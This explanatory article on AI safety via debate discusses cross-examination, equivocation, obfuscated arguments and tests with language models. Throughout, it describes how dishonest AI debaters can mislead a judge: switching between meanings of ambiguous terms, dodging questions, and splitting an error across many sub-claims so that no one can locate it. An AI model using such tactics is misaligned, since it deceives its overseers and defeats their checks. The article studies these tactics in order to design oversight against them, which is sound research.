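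In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or said they were too unclear to answer. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. These observations come from people who took part in many debates, since the team had given up its statistical comparisons. Research on the unstructured format continues, for example in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

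Barnes and colleagues responded with their system of rounds, in which the debate narrows to one disputed claim at a time, making it harder to change the subject. But a claim and its supporting points had to fit into 250 characters, and dishonest debaters began to exploit the ambiguity of such short statements.

### One phrase with two readings

Suppose a debater wants to establish a false conclusion, Y, and argues:

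1. X is true.
2. If X is true, Y is true.

Suppose a debater argues for Y in two steps, first claiming X and then claiming that X implies Y. X is ambiguous: it is true on one reading, but implies Y only on another, where it is false. If the opponent attacks the first step, the debater says they meant the true reading. If the opponent attacks the second, the debater switches to the reading that implies Y. Each reply is correct on its own, but no single reading makes both steps correct. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, says they meant a more modest one.

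One of the physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the water spills over. This argument depends on what "the iceberg" includes.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would that make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
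| The ice alone | Yes | No, because the air no longer displaces any water |
| The ice and the trapped air | No | Yes |

The honest debater could explain that the opponent relied on the total displacement in one place and defended only the displacement of the ice in another. Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. The judge had to compare two passages and see why the difference mattered, within a tight character limit. They expected this to be harder with less familiar concepts, since displacement is fairly easy to understand.

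The judge can't rule against every debater who is ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. A few hundred characters are rarely enough to define every term, and taking a claim out of a longer argument removes the context that made its meaning clear. If ambiguity alone lost the debate, a dishonest debater could win by finding a second meaning in an honest statement.

Asking the debater what it means helps if the claim has only two readings and the answer is short. But a definition may contain ambiguous terms of its own. The debater also answers after seeing where the opponent's argument is going, so it can choose whichever meaning is easier to defend.

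### Questioning a copy that has not seen the later debate

Cross-examination takes away that last advantage. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, it works as follows.

1. A debater writes a claim.
2. The opponent chooses a question about the claim, up to 200 characters long.
3. A copy of the debater, as it was just after writing the claim, answers in up to 200 characters. It has not seen anything that happened later.
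4. The opponent uses the answer to decide which part of the argument to attack.
5. The opponent can show the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument of its own.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it.

Their example continues the dispute over how many prime numbers there are up to 10. There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose the dishonest debater reaches five by counting three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the only prime is 7.

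The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent to define "between 5 and 10" with inequality signs. The copy replies that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater now knows to attack the claim that there are two such primes, and the judge can see that there is only one. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

The same method works on the iceberg. If the copy says "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If the copy says the term includes the air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes and doesn't sink. A debater whose copies give conflicting definitions has contradicted itself, and the opponent can show the judge both answers. A debater can also refuse to say whether a claim is true, but if it later relies on that claim, the opponent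 can quote the refusal.

People cannot forget a debate on request, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for forgetting that human debaters can use. In one, the debaters replay the debate from the disputed claim whenever a definition comes as a surprise. In the other, debaters work in teams of two, and one member of each team leaves the room while the others debate and keep notes on what they mean. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed a definition, the opponent's partner reads the debate and notes up to the disputed claim and answers the same question as the opponent. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the person who was outside. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate. The researchers had not tested the team version when they described it.

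### The theoretical gain

The advantage of cross-examination is easier to state exactly for computer programs. Suppose a program runs for about a million steps, and one debater lies about the result. The honest debater asks what was in the program's memory at the halfway point. At least one half of the run must contain an error, so the honest debater picks that half and asks about its midpoint. After 20 questions, one step is left for the judge to check.

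This works only if the judge can read the whole memory. If it is too large, the dishonest debater has to summarise it, and many memory states will fit the summary. The debater can then assume one state when defending the first half and another when defending the second, as it did with the two meanings of "the iceberg". With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate about single digits in the memory. Those copies don't know which half is in dispute, so they must either describe one fixed run of the program, which contains an error the honest debater can find, or contradict one another.

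Ordinary debate can settle the questions in PSPACE, those that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory. Adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer could check step by step, even if the proof is exponentially long. The judge reads only a tiny part of the proof.

The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows everything the other knows, so the honest one can predict the other's answers. Irving and colleagues called their own PSPACE result only an analogy, since they did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every PSPACE problem. That caution applies even more strongly to NEXP.

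Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove a more modest result that doesn't require the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. If a task takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other gives the location of a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that location. The number of human judgments required doesn't grow with the number of steps. However, the method covers only tasks that have a complete argument of manageable length, which people could check given enough time. The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that those judgments are sound.

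The same paper has a version for judgments on which people differ. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of whether caffeine helps students learn that leaves out studies with "clear methodological flaws". The debater doing the review excludes a study and estimates that 75% of human raters would find such a flaw in it. If the opponent objects, raters examine the study, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. A debater therefore can't win by adopting a convenient definition of "clear", because the result depends on how the raters use the word.

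A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), uses "cross-examination" for a different procedure, in which one side performs a computation and the other accepts it or points to an error. Neither side has to answer without knowing what was said later in the debate.

### Erasing a model's memory

Cross-examination is much easier with language models than with people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer can run a second copy of the model, or ask the same model the question after removing earlier debate messages from its input.

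In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a rule for AI debaters meant to prevent what they call path-dependent lying, where a debater calls a statement true in one line of argument but would call it false in another. At any point, a debater may erase the opponent's memory of the current debate and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. The commitment carries over to the main debate, and the opponent incurs a penalty for contradicting it.

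Ordinary follow-up questions do not keep a claim's meaning fixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges could question either GPT-4o debater or ask for clarification in each of three rounds. The debaters could see the earlier exchange when they answered, so they could adjust their definitions to suit the debate so far.

### Deciding whether two answers conflict

To catch a contradiction, somebody has to decide whether two differently worded answers really disagree. This is the problem of answer equivalence, which commenters on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues soon raised.

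One commenter pointed out a loophole in the team version. The challenger's partner has an even chance of guessing correctly, so a debater who expects to lose should always demand a challenge. The commenter proposed allowing only yes-or-no questions, with the challenger winning if the two teammates give different answers, so that no guess is needed. But a challenger could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even honest teammates might disagree, such as a harder version of the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

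A reply defended letting debaters answer in their own words. If one teammate says "dog" and the other says "canine", a person can decide whether the difference matters. The two answers agree if the question is whether the animal was a cat, but not if it might have been a wolf. A program that compares only the letters would report a contradiction in both cases.

Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem but catch fewer changes in meaning. In a guessing game where one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions about it, the first player can cheat by changing the word whenever the other gets close, as long as the new word fits every earlier answer. Asking a teammate for the word would expose this, but a yes-or-no question might not. Two dishonest teammates could also agree to say "yes" to everything. One suggested remedy was to reverse the question at random, so that one teammate hears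 "Is it a dog?" and the other "Is it not a dog?" This restricts the challenger to questions that are easy to reverse. Another reply pointed out that the challenger could phrase its question so that a "yes" helps its case.

With AI debaters, a judge or a matching model would have to make the same decision. If it wrongly flags a contradiction, an honest debater may lose the whole debate, because Barnes and colleagues told judges to rule against anyone they caught lying. If it misses a real change of meaning, the equivocation succeeds.

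The debate rules let a debater ask copies of its opponent the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show, which makes false alarms more likely. If a dishonest debater's copies give one meaning 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, asking ten times will produce both meanings about 97% of the time. But if 5% of an honest debater's answers are worded so awkwardly that they appear to contradict its argument, asking ten times will produce at least one such answer about 40% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would let the honest debater's good answers count in its favour.

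### Whether training would settle

Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side would gain by switching. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another but the opponent, also a copy of the same model, can't predict what they will say.

They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players think alike. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they cannot communicate in secret. If one team always plays rock, the other can predict it and play paper. If the players choose at random, teammates match only a third of the time. Debaters trained in such a game might never stop changing strategy.

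An honest debater doesn't have the same problem, because it doesn't need to be unpredictable. In the settings that Brown-Cohen and colleagues study, the honest side has a strategy that wins more often than not against every opponent, so its success doesn't depend on the dishonest side settling on one strategy. But this helps only if training finds the honest strategy, and the instability could make that strategy harder to learn.

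### Errors that neither side can find

Cross-examination reveals what a debater means, but it doesn't help when the meaning is clear and neither debater knows where the mistake is, as in an obfuscated argument.

Barnes found an example while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. The judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but would have had to compare two large arguments to do so, which the rounds were supposed to make unnecessary.

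The write-up also describes a simpler case, in which the debaters disagree about whether any string of zeros and ones has a certain property. The honest debater has a sound argument that one exists but does not know which. The dishonest debater claims that no string beginning with 0 has the property, and that no string beginning with 1 does either. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can only guess which, and must guess again at each following digit. If the strings have 20 digits and only one has the property, the honest debater will find it about once in a million debates. Cross-examining the dishonest debater doesn't help, because its claims are precise and consistent and it doesn't know where the string is either.

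A debater can also create this situation by dividing an error among several parts of a claim. Suppose it claims a total that is 8 too high, and the debaters can count exactly only after splitting the total into 64 parts. The debater can make 8 of the parts one too high and leave the rest correct. An opponent who can't tell which parts are wrong then has only a one in eight chance of picking a wrong one.

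Shah and colleagues still listed obfuscated arguments as an open problem in 2025. One proposed solution is prover–estimator debate, in which one side gives probabilities instead of locating the error, but Guan and Hou found that it failed in training. They tested it on reading-comprehension questions, using a model with only about one billion parameters in both roles. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the training method, not just to the model's size, but experiments with such a small model give little indication of how a much larger one would learn.

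### What follow-up questions can guarantee

If nobody can locate an error, the judge can check randomly chosen parts of the argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a September 2026 analysis, works out how much confidence such checks justify when the checker makes mistakes. It concerns a single AI defending one claim without an opponent. The claim must stay fixed during a review, and a revised answer starts a new one.

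The analysis separates clarification from evidence. In its example, an AI claims to have produced a conference schedule without conflicts. Asking the AI to explain an entry may suggest where to look next, but its answer is not evidence for accepting the schedule. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says. Checking a randomly chosen requirement against the original records qualifies. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks at least one, each such check has at least a 1% chance of finding a problem.

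Human error reduces that chance. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check performed correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs it correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

For the schedule, *q* is 0.99. If *c* is 0.9, the result is 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. The organiser must also avoid rejecting a good schedule by mistake. The table shows the consequences for different levels of human reliability, assuming the AI always supplies the right records.

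| Checks performed correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 299 | 74% |
| 99% | 302 | 5% |
| 90% | 332 | almost 0 |

The last column assumes the worst case, where every human slip leads to rejection. Even so, random checking is a poor method here, since going through the whole list once would take only 100 checks. An opponent who knew where the conflict was could point to it, and the judge would only need to check that entry.

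Random checks work better when each one is likely to expose an error. One test of matrix multiplication catches a wrong result at least half the time. Under the analysis's assumptions about human effort and reliability, a person who runs this test five times would accept a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. A person who did the whole multiplication once could accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time, because a slip is more likely in a long calculation. The researchers did not test any of this with people. Most arguments in prose also have neither a complete list of requirements nor a test with a known success rate, so the guarantee would not cover a dispute over what "the iceberg" means.

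### Tests with language models

No strong test of cross-examination between debating language models exists yet. Barnes and colleagues said that it seemed to help in their human debates, but their evidence was a set of worked examples. Kenton and colleagues trained their model in debates that consisted of a solution, a critique and sometimes a rebuttal, with no questions to earlier copies of a debater. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing to the opening critique, but they studied programs and logic puzzles, where terms have fixed meanings and equivocation is difficult, so their result may not apply to claims whose meaning can shift.

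*Cross-Examiner* (2025) comes closest, though it doesn't involve a debate. It breaks a multiple-choice question and a model's explanation of its answer into simple statements. It then generates yes-or-no follow-up questions and works out which answers would be consistent with the explanation. Another component compares the model's actual answers with the expected ones. This shows that software can generate the questions, but the model being questioned has no reward for hiding an inconsistency.

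*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater to stick to a general position, partly to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous language. In one example, a debater who argued that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research on supersonic aircraft also had to maintain that such aircraft had never existed, while the opponent had to argue that the policy restricted an existing market. The rule keeps debaters from drifting towards the other side's position, but it doesn't define the terms used in each argument. Consultants had to follow the same rule, so comparing debate with consultancy does not show how much the rule helped.

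A perfect test for shifting answers would still miss wrong answers that stay the same. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes simulations in which one language model questioned another, and the researchers recorded how often the questioner accepted an answer that never changed. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 101 of 151 right ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model. Haiku could probably answer many of the science questions itself, so these low rates may not hold for harder questions.

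A debater that repeats the same error gives its opponent a fixed claim to challenge, but the opponent must recognise the error, and a copy of the same model often won't. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that methods for detecting errors from a model's own responses or internal activity did poorly when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Different models rarely shared these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Using different models as debaters might therefore expose more mistakes, but the argument for cross-examination depends on the honest debater being able to predict its opponent's answers, which is much easier when the two are copies.
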